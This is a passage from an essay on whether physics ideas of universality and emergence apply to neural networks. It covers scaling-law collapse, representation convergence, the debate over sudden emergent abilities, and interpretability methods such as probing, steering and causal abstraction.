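The work closest to this standard is on untrained networks. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, sent pairs of inputs through networks with random weights and tracked the difference ρ between the two signals, defined as one minus their correlation, from layer to layer. If the weights are small, the signals become identical and ρ falls to zero, but if the weights are large, even a tiny difference grows and ρ stays above zero in the deepest layers. Researchers call the border between these phases the edge of chaos.

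Two signals that are identical in one layer remain identical in every later one. Physicists know similar transitions from other systems, such as an epidemic that cannot restart once nobody is infected. For an infinitely wide, fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, the change in ρ per layer is approximately

γδρ − κρ²

where δ is how far the spread of the weights lies above the border, and γ and κ are constants. Above the border, ρ settles where the two terms cancel, at γδ/κ. It therefore grows in direct proportion to δ, which gives β = 1, the mean-field value for this type of transition. Exactly at the border only the second term is left, and after l layers ρ is about 1/(κl). In one of their examples κ is 0.233, so ρ falls to about 0.04 after 100 layers.

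The exponents are the same for several smooth choices of the nonlinear function φ, although κ varies. They change if φ has a kink at zero, as it does for units that replace negative values with zero, so the kink is a relevant detail.

So is the pattern of connections. Convolutional networks, which developers often use for images, connect each unit only to nearby positions in the previous layer. They apply several sets of weights at every position, and the output of each set is a channel. With a finite number of channels, ρ fluctuates randomly, and these fluctuations are relevant. Tamai and colleagues conclude that such networks belong to the directed percolation class, which also describes liquid seeping downward through porous rock. Its β is about 0.276 for one-dimensional data and 0.58 for two-dimensional data such as images. The classes also differ in how quickly the signals merge at the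 border:

| Untrained network | Class | ρ after l layers is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, smooth φ | Mean-field | 1/l |
| Fully connected, φ with a kink | Separate exponent | 1/l² |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional | Directed percolation | 1/l^0.16 |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional | Directed percolation | 1/l^0.45 |

The evidence for the convolutional networks is weaker. Tamai and colleagues derived the mean-field exponents from the equations, but took the percolation exponents from earlier research and checked whether their curves coincided after rescaling. They also chose the border's position to get the best match. The curves matched fairly well, more closely in two dimensions than in one.

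Even where the universality is secure, a developer can't choose a network's depth from its class alone, because the right depth depends on κ, which is not universal. Tamai and colleagues found that a wide network at the border learns well only if κ times its depth is in a suitable range. If this product is too small, the network trains slowly, and if it is too large, the network does badly on new data.

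### Loss curves that fall on one line

Physicists often test for universality by rescaling measurements from several systems and checking whether they fall on a single curve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a collapse in the training of transformers, the attention-based architecture behind most language models. The models had about 10 to 80 million parameters and were trained to predict chess moves or the next piece of a small image. Each was trained for the length that made the best use of computation at its size.

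The loss curves for models of all sizes nearly coincided after the floor E was subtracted from each loss, the difference was divided by its value at the end of training, and the result was plotted against the fraction of training completed. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves for different sizes differed less over much of the run than the original curves from repeated runs of one model.

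The scaling law explains most of this. In the earlier example, a model with a billion parameters finishes 0.8 above the floor, with 0.4 from its limited size and 0.4 from its limited data. Halfway through training at a constant learning rate, the data term is larger by a factor of 2^⅓, or 1.26, so the model is 0.90 above the floor, 13 percent more than at the end. A model with eight times the parameters and data is 0.45 above the floor halfway through and 0.4 above it at the end, again a difference of 13 percent. The curves coincide because the best training length keeps the two terms in a fixed proportion. When Qiu and colleagues increased the data faster than this, the curves separated.

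The collapse is therefore mostly another view of the scaling law. It covers different sizes of one design, and each learning-rate schedule has its own curve. This is like testing large and small pieces of the same magnet, which is a weaker test of universality than comparing a magnet with a fluid. The collapse does improve on the infinite-width limit. Vyas and colleagues saw networks of different widths drift apart late in training, but these curves agree to the end because model size and training length grow together.

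Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters and worked out which settings have to match. These are the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter and a quantity they call τ:

τ = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the number of tokens used in each step, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. τ is roughly the fraction of the training run over which the optimizer averages its updates. Changing B, η or λ had the same effect on the shape of the curve if it changed τ by the same amount. These three settings affect the shape almost entirely through τ, so their individual values hardly matter once τ is fixed. The curves for Meta's Llama-2 models do not collapse onto one another, because both τ and the number of tokens per parameter vary between model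 sizes.

Bergsma and colleagues found a practical use for the collapse. When they trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical fault made the run depart from the shared curve well before the loss itself began to rise.

### Whether data or architecture sets the exponents

Loss curves for different architectures could belong to one universality class if they had the same scaling exponents. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that for many deep networks the text determines the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data. Their argument uses two properties of text: the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−c, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls toward its floor as n^−g.

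A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about 1/√P in these correlations. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance where n^−c equals 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/2c). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining loss comes from context too far back to use. That loss is proportional to n^−g, or

P^(−g/2c)

The measured values for a collection of simple stories, g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Doubling the data should cut the loss above the floor by 12 percent for the stories and 9 percent for the articles. Transformers modeled on GPT-2 and on Llama both agreed with these predictions within the estimated errors.

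Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad group of deep networks forms a universality class with these exponents, while shallow networks and methods with frozen features fall outside it. This is the most complete proposal for trained networks because it gives both an exponent and a reason why the architecture should not affect it. It also partly answers the complaint that nobody can derive scaling exponents. But the theory assumes that a network learns quickly within the usable distance, there is no phase transition, and the tests covered only a few tens of tokens of context.

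Other measurements are harder to reconcile with it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points that contained no power laws. The loss still followed scaling laws, so scaling laws don't require power laws in the data. They then replaced real text with increasingly simple imitations. The exponent for parameters changed steadily, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5, well above Cagnetta and colleagues' values. The two groups used different text and different fits, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving the loss floor out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Differences between exponents from different laboratories may therefore be due more to the fits than to the networks.

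Studies that compare architectures find that some changes matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so they had a better scaling exponent. Improvements to transformers since 2017 saved a roughly constant factor of computation and barely changed the exponent. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might help the LSTMs.

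Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found changes to transformers that affect the scaling exponent. One adds layers partway through training. Another rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an earlier group. To reach the same loss, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much computation as a model with both changes at 10¹⁸ operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰. They tuned each design separately. The model with only the second change lost its better exponent when they trained it with the standard transformer's settings, so earlier studies may have missed such effects.

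Architecture can affect how fast a model improves, but it has less influence on how the model's performance on one kind of text relates to its performance on another. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that this relationship depends mainly on the training data and hardly changes when Mamba, which does not use attention, replaces Llama.

### The same picture from the same noise

Simon and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which diffusion models with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. One model was a transformer, and others used the U-Net, a convolutional design.

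This agreement is more detailed than a shared exponent because it extends to individual outputs. Some agreement is expected if the models remove noise by a fixed procedure with no further randomness. A perfect estimate of the noise at each step then determines which picture each starting point leads to, so any two models that learned the same distribution perfectly would have to agree. But a model that perfectly fitted a finite set of training pictures would only reproduce those pictures. When different architectures agree on new pictures, they must depart from the perfect fit in similar ways.

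Simon and colleagues cite theories that predict these pictures quite accurately by assuming that networks rely on nearby pixels and adapt to shapes in the image. That begins to explain why the choice of architecture matters so little. But the experiment has no exponent or transition, and nothing comparable to the threefold growth that lets a physicist predict which details will stop mattering.

### Whether representations converge

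Networks might also resemble each other internally. A network's representation of an input is the list of activations the input produces in some layer. Unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in another, so researchers compare how similar the representations of different inputs are within each network. For example, they might ask whether two networks both represent a picture of a dog as closer to a wolf than to a bus.

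*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, Huh and colleagues found the nearest other pictures in the vision model and the nearest other captions in the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models shared more neighbors with the vision models, and the effect was stronger for larger vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality.

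The highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is far above chance, because with 1,000 pairs and ten neighbors each, unrelated representations would share about 1 percent of their neighbors. But most of the neighbors still differed, and Huh and colleagues left open whether such a score counts as strong agreement.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For example, suppose we measure similarity by how well weighted sums of one network's activations can reproduce the other's. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, such sums can reproduce almost any list of 1,000 numbers, including random ones. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared, but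 the agreement about which inputs are neighbors remained.

Both results can be true at once. Two networks might each place dogs near wolves and cars near buses, but differ in how far they place the animals from the vehicles. The evidence that networks group the same things together is stronger than the evidence that they share the same overall arrangement. Similar groupings are a much weaker form of agreement than two materials having the same critical exponent.

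### The alternative of convergent evolution

Simon and colleagues also draw an analogy to convergent evolution in biology. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water. Networks may likewise resemble each other because they learn from similar data and face similar tasks.

The two explanations differ on what should happen when the data change. Behavior should stay the same if coarse-graining erased the details of the data along with those of the network, but change if networks adapt to their data. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents differ between stories and Wikipedia, which favors adaptation. The captions in Huh and colleagues' test describe the pictures they are compared with, so a language model and a vision model can represent them similarly without any general law of networks. Simon and colleagues note that networks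 trained on different photo collections also develop similar representations, but photographs of objects and of places share many statistics, such as how detail is distributed between large and small scales.

Convergent evolution currently seems to me the better explanation for trained networks. It still allows many details of a network to be irrelevant, because networks with very different designs can learn similar solutions. However, it gives no rule for predicting which differences will disappear. The renormalization group provides such a rule for magnets, but nobody has an equivalent for trained networks.

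Either explanation would be a reason to describe networks above the level of weights, since a property that survives a change of architecture cannot depend on particular weights. But if the property comes from the data, the best terms for describing it may also come from the data. Larger networks would then need new terms when they learn structure that smaller ones miss, but the existing terms should still work where larger networks only represent the same structure in more similar ways.

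## Anderson as an authority for sudden gains in ability

Writers on AI mostly cite Anderson to support the claim that language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they grow. They say that nobody could have foreseen these gains from smaller models, and that "More Is Different" gives a reason to expect them. Writers began citing Anderson this way in 2022, and later authors have made claims that go well beyond what he wrote.

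### From uranium to language models

In January 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published a series of essays arguing that future AI systems would differ in kind from existing ones. He took from Anderson the idea that a change in quantity can produce something qualitatively different and unexpected. He called this emergence, and kept the term "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. One of his sharp cases was uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but sets off a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed densely. The division of labor was a gradual case. Almost everyone in a small population had to farm or hunt, but larger populations produced enough food for many people to do other work.

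Steinhardt's examples from AI also included both gradual and sharp changes. A gigabyte of computer storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990, and falling prices gradually made it practical to learn from large collections of data. A sharper change, called grokking, occurred in small networks trained on mathematical puzzles. They fitted their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps, but their accuracy on new examples stayed near zero until about 100,000 steps, when it suddenly rose. Steinhardt concluded that people who forecast AI by extending past trends should expect those trends to break.

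He conceded that four examples were not many, so in a further essay he looked at how common emergence is in other sciences. He considered biology the best comparison, because evolution and gradient descent both build complicated objects out of simple parts. Several of his biological examples involve a minimum size for doing a job. Small molecules, for instance, cannot carry a genome because they have too few possible states. Such minimum sizes are a good reason to expect large systems to do things that small ones cannot, but they involve no new law and can be worked out by counting.

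In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published five months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapted Steinhardt's definition and described it as "rooted in" Anderson's essay. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. In a typical example, scores stayed near chance up to a certain scale and then rose well above chance. Wei and colleagues called this pattern a phase transition and held that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Steinhardt had distinguished qualitative change from sharp change, but much of the later writing on language models conflates them.

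The size at which an ability appeared varied between models and training methods. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. When researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps, the training began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. Google's 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat guessing on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and another model with 137 billion parameters did not. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed.

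McKenzie reports that this paper received more than 5,500 citations in four years, and credits it with making the idea of a phase transition in language models "concrete and rigorous". That is too generous by the standards physicists apply to magnets, because the paper does not identify an order parameter or show that the transitions sharpen with size, as the checklist for symmetry breaking requires.

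Writers also became firmer in crediting Anderson. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani credited his essay with popularizing the concept of emergence, though he had not used the word in it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci went further and listed a passage from the essay as "Anderson's definition" of emergent abilities. They suggested that, for language models, his levels of complexity could be orders of magnitude of parameters and computation.

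Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, wrote that Anderson's thesis "legitimizes the expectation" of abrupt reorganizations in large networks. They trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found a point early in training when its output changed from fragments to coherent words. The model stayed the same size throughout, so an increase in the number of parts did not cause this change.

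### What Anderson wrote about sudden change

These borrowings have some basis. Steinhardt's definition is close to Marx's remark, which Anderson quoted at the end of his essay, that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Anderson also wrote that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry, and he considered mathematically sharp transitions essential to the theory of large systems.

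But those transitions happen in a sample that is already very large, when a condition such as its temperature changes. His examples change gradually as the number of particles grows. He described the football-shaped nucleus, for instance, as "merely approaching macroscopic behavior". Nothing in the essay implies that adding parts one at a time should produce a sudden change.

Anderson's levels are not orders of magnitude either, because a larger network has the same kind of parts as a smaller one. Berti and colleagues acknowledge in the same survey that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense. That is a better reading of him than their suggestion about orders of magnitude.

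The word "extrapolation" makes the two claims look more alike than they are. Anderson wrote that nobody can understand a large aggregate by simple extrapolation from a few particles. Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models, but even a smaller model with six billion parameters is already a large aggregate. Extending a trend also differs from deriving a result from underlying laws. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss although nobody can derive the exponents, and a trend can break for reasons that researchers could derive afterward.

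### How ten small steps make one large one

The standard example of a jump is still three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters answered 1, 8 and 80 percent of the problems correctly. Even 1 percent is better than guessing, because always answering 1,099, the most common sum of two three-digit numbers, would be right about 0.1 percent of the time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. They began with the loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. A model with loss ℓ on a token gets it right with probability p = e^(−ℓ), which also changes smoothly. But an addition problem normally counts as correct only if every token in the answer is right, which has probability p^k for an answer of k tokens if errors are independent.

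Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that three models of increasing size get 50, 80 and 95 percent of tokens right:

| Accuracy per token | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The middle column appears to show an ability that is absent in the smallest model, barely present in the next and strong in the largest. The last column shows the same three models making fewer mistakes with each increase in size.

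The GPT-3 scores can be converted in the same way. If every answer had four digits and errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent would correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 percent of the digits right. Between the first two models, the original score rises by about 6 percentage points for each doubling in size, and between the last two by about 19. The single-digit score rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 11, so its improvement slows down over the same range where the original score's appears to speed up.

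Small tests make the effect worse. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly would get every question wrong on about nine in ten 100-question tests, so it would seem to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models extra problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and found that all of them did better than chance. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

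Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. When there are two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 gets no credit, while a probability of 0.51 earns full credit. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right one, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps in LaMDA, a Google language model, disappeared when they switched to this score. Berti and colleagues point out that this comparison covered only three tasks.

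The argument is also weaker for multiple choice than for addition. A test with a thousand questions averages a thousand separate thresholds, so its score jumps only if the model's preferred answer changes on many questions at about the same scale. The scoring rule does not explain why that would happen.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a list of claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks. Over 92 percent of the jumps appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact matching of the answer. That figure would mean less if most of the tasks used those metrics anyway. They also warned that a few jumps are likely to appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and some ten families of models give nearly 90,000 combinations to search.

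Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's most direct demonstration used image networks, where nobody had reported sudden gains in ability. They trained networks of increasing size to recognize handwritten digits, and accuracy on single digits rose smoothly. When they gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly, a sudden "ability" appeared.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but thought this did not fully explain the jumps because they also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

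### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, if a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They add that some of the smooth curves in the mirage paper are plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, which can make a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gradual.

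They also cite tasks where jumps remained under metrics that give partial credit, including translation from French to English. Steinhardt had used the same kind of example. GPT-3's score on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, rose from about 5 to 25 as the model went from 100 million to 400 million parameters. But a metric can give partial credit without being smooth. BLEU multiplies its scores for sequences of different lengths, so a zero for one length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the three-word phrase "hello there general" can score zero against an identical reference, because it contains no sequence of four words.

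Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, produced stronger evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On several benchmarks, including a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scores stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. They found the same pattern when they used the Brier score.

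Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This takes the phrase "more is different" further from the number of parts, because a small model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss usually performed about equally well, whatever their size, but they caution that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after the kind of training text changed.

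A single change that affects all the questions is a more likely explanation than a model learning 57 subjects at once. A model might, for example, know many of the answers before it learns to match them to the letters A to D. Experiments with prompts give some support to this kind of explanation. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and others in which four families of language models, without worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing on all but two of 22 tasks. Many separate jumps might therefore have had one cause, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The models in that study are now old, and later ones do well on much harder tests.

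Another experiment in the survey shows a real jump with an ordinary explanation. Researchers mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how much of them a model memorized. Below a critical share of the mixture, the model learned almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss as well as in the scores. The researchers attributed them to limited capacity. A model does best by storing the text that reduces its overall loss the most, so it learns rare facts only when they become common enough or the model becomes large enough. Similarly, the network with two weights learns nothing until the signal exceeds the weight decay.

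Analysis of large populations of models provides evidence against sudden gains. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of public models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other, on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. Scores changed gradually and sometimes fell. But pooling so many models could hide jumps. If ten families of models each improve abruptly at a different size, their average score will rise gradually.

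### One model, many random seeds

A plot of scores against model size usually includes only one model of each size, because training large models is expensive. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how much such a plot depends on chance. They trained small transformers on tasks such as addition, then tested them on longer problems than those they were trained on. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao's team trained between 200 and 250 models of each size, which differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data.

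At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. As an invented example, suppose every run scores either 5 or 90 percent, and the chance of a high score is 10 percent for small models, 50 percent for medium ones and 90 percent for large ones. The average score rises steadily from about 14 to 48 to 82 percent. But someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 5 to 90 percent, and where it occurs depends on the random seeds.

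In the experiments, both the chance of success and the average score of the successful runs improved smoothly with size. So the jump in a single series of models was real, but the scale at which it happened depended partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues found that they could make progress look either sudden or gradual by choosing different seeds.

They also tested two existing language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of each model with random weights and continued training it with 80 different seeds. The two clusters remained when they used a continuous score based on the loss per token, so the scoring rule had not created them.

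This result resembles Anderson's physics more than the arithmetic of ten tokens does. A magnet below its transition also has two likely states, and an average over many magnets hides them. Two clusters suggest that the networks are finding two different solutions, which might need different descriptions. The scores alone cannot establish this, so a researcher would have to compare the insides of successful and unsuccessful networks of the same size. That would be more informative than comparing a large network with a small one, because all the differences between the networks would come from the seed.

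### What a threshold in a score shows

A jump that comes only from multiplying probabilities is not a case of "more is different" in Anderson's sense. The chance of getting all ten tokens right follows from the accuracy per token, without any new variable or law.

Such a jump can still matter greatly to a model's users. Suppose a software agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the agent finishes about 0.6 percent of its jobs. At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent. An improvement of less than five percentage points per step therefore turns a useless agent into a valuable one. Jason Wei argued similarly in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. Calling such a change a "mirage" is misleading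 because the change decides whether a model is useful.

Some surprise remains even with the formula. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that abilities are still unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, and when. A developer can use p^k to forecast the score on long answers only after measuring p on models large enough to reveal its trend.

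Researchers can also use the formula to look for something new. It assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. If 80 percent of tokens are right and errors are independent, 11 percent of ten-token answers will be completely right. If the errors all fall in the same answers, the figure could be as high as 80 percent. A large gap between the measured score and p^k would mean that the tokens succeed or fail together. The cause might be ordinary, such as a mixture of easy and hard questions, or it might be a procedure inside the network that produces the whole answer.

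A jump can be physically real and still require no new law, as in a uranium chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. Suppose each fission leads on average to r further ones. If r is less than 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − r) fissions, which is 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is greater than 1, the chain can keep growing until the fuel heats up and spreads apart. A larger lump of uranium has a higher r because it has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes.

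The number r is a useful summary of many details, but it describes a lump of uranium below the critical mass as well as one above it. A physicist can measure how neutrons behave in small samples and calculate how much uranium would sustain a reaction, which is the kind of extrapolation that Anderson said fails for complex systems. Steinhardt's best-known example of "more is different" is therefore a case where the constructionist approach works.

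The lack of a sudden jump in ability also proves little about whether a network needs a new level of description. Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that larger models perform better but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments cannot settle that question, because they measured only the models' outputs. Temperature becomes a good variable for a gas without any sudden change as molecules are added. Similarly, a network's accuracy could rise smoothly while the network builds a procedure that can be described only in new terms.

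### New variables as the test

Krakauer and colleagues want to take the word "emergence" back from this dispute. They reserve it for abilities that come with new coarse-grained variables inside the network, ones that screen off the weights and activations. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any real case:

1. **Scaling:** adding parts produces a new organization with a shorter description.
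2. **Criticality:** a rapid change leads to an organization that needs a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system makes use of compressed representations of its own.
4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. **Generalization:** what it learned for one task helps with different ones.

For Krakauer and colleagues, a sudden change counts only in the second condition, and even there it is not enough without the new description. They apply this to double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Some researchers have called this emergent, but Krakauer and colleagues reply that the same pattern occurs in ordinary regression, which fits a line or curve to data. They are more impressed by unpublished work on an image network, in which the peak of the error coincided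 with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights.

They see another problem with comparisons to physics. A magnet's temperature is a single number, but a language model's "scale" refers to a huge collection of interdependent words, parameters, or both. Increasing scale may therefore change many things at once, including what the training text contains.

They call crystals "knowledge-out" systems because their structure comes from simple parts and rules, and language models "knowledge-in" systems because much of their structure comes from the training data. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed its atoms to do so. It is less surprising that a language model trained on a great deal of arithmetic can do arithmetic. In the extreme, a model could have an internal counterpart for every detail of its data, and it would then need no coarse-grained variables.

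The distinction is a good reason to demand more evidence before calling language models' abilities emergent, but a weaker reason to deny that they are. Krakauer and colleagues write that people would hardly use the word for a property that extensive training had "programmed", but their own list of emergent phenomena in knowledge-in systems includes the kind of memory that Hopfield modeled. Someone chooses every pattern that a Hopfield network stores, but the overlaps between the network's state and those patterns are still excellent higher-level variables. Anderson's argument concerns whether a structure has a compact description, which is a separate question from where the structure came from.

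Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. They write that a gifted mathematician is not just a "vast assemblage of diverse calculators" but someone who sees analogies and explains many things with a few ideas, and they saw little reason to expect this of language models. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checked version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A collection of separate calculating skills seems unlikely to have produced this proof, so the doubts Krakauer and colleagues had about machine intelligence are now much less convincing. However, the proof does not show whether the models relied on a few compact internal concepts or on a very large number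 of specialized ones.

Berti and colleagues make the criterion testable by asking whether a simple internal circuit tracks an ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behavior, and whether the weights still help predict the behavior once the circuit is known. Researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's full catalogue this way.

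## Abstract representations in larger language models

A larger language model may contain variables that a smaller one lacks, such as whether a sentence is true or which rule a pattern follows. Researchers have to show that such a variable is present in the larger model's activations, and that the model uses it, before they can usefully ask whether smaller models have it too.

### Probes, steering and causal abstraction

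A probe is a small model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations for a token and the researcher fits w and b to known answers. For example, a researcher might run thousands of city names through a language model, fit a probe to the latitudes of half the cities and test it on the other half. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about latitude, but the language model may never use that information.

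Steering tests whether the model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds that direction while the model runs and watches how the output changes. Swapping is more specific, because it replaces one set of activations with those from another prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its output was "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated the features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento".

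Probing and steering can give different results. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a probe was more than 93 percent accurate at all 26 layers of a model, but steering in the early layers had no effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports the reverse in a Gemma model from Google. Subtracting the average activation for one class from the average for the other gave a direction that scored only 0.596 as a probe for truthfulness, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the same direction still changed the model's behavior.

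Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that when the target was a common word such as "that", steering with many randomly chosen features made it 10 to 200 times as likely. The word was very unlikely to begin with, and almost any steering makes frequent words more likely.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test. The researcher writes a simple high-level program, matches its variables to parts of the network, makes the same change in both and checks whether they still give the same answer. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran a test of this kind on small networks that complete patterns. Given "cup dog cup pen hat", the network should answer "pen", because the first three words follow the rule ABA. Given "cup dog dog pen hat", it should answer "hat", because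 they follow ABB. A program for this task needs only one internal variable:

1. Set R to ABA if the third word matches the first, or to ABB if it matches the second.
2. If R is ABA, output the fourth word. If R is ABB, output the fifth.

Suppose we set R to ABB but keep the input "cup dog cup pen hat". The program then outputs "hat". To make the matching change in the network, Li and Webb took its activations at the third word, subtracted their average over 1,000 ABA prompts and added their average over 1,000 ABB prompts. If the network also switches to "hat", the two levels agree. The flip rate is the share of new prompts on which the network switches to the other rule's answer.

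This resembles Carroll and Parola's test of an effective theory, but it also requires the levels to agree after someone interferes with the system. Even a flip rate of 100 percent shows only that R controls the answer. To show that R screens off the other activations, a researcher would also have to change those and find that the choice between the two words stays the same.

### Features shared across languages

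Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual in this task, 20 were active in all three languages. Some represented small size and others represented the idea of an opposite, while separate features represented the language.

To test these groups, they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. However, they had to make the synonym features unnaturally strong. The answer changed only at about four times the features' usual strength, and they used six times for the swap. Only 10 of the 27 features mattered enough to appear in the simplified circuits for all three languages.

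To compare models, Anthropic's researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and counted the features active in both versions, as a share of those active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or a third. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese or French and Chinese. Anthropic summarized this as shared circuitry increasing with scale.

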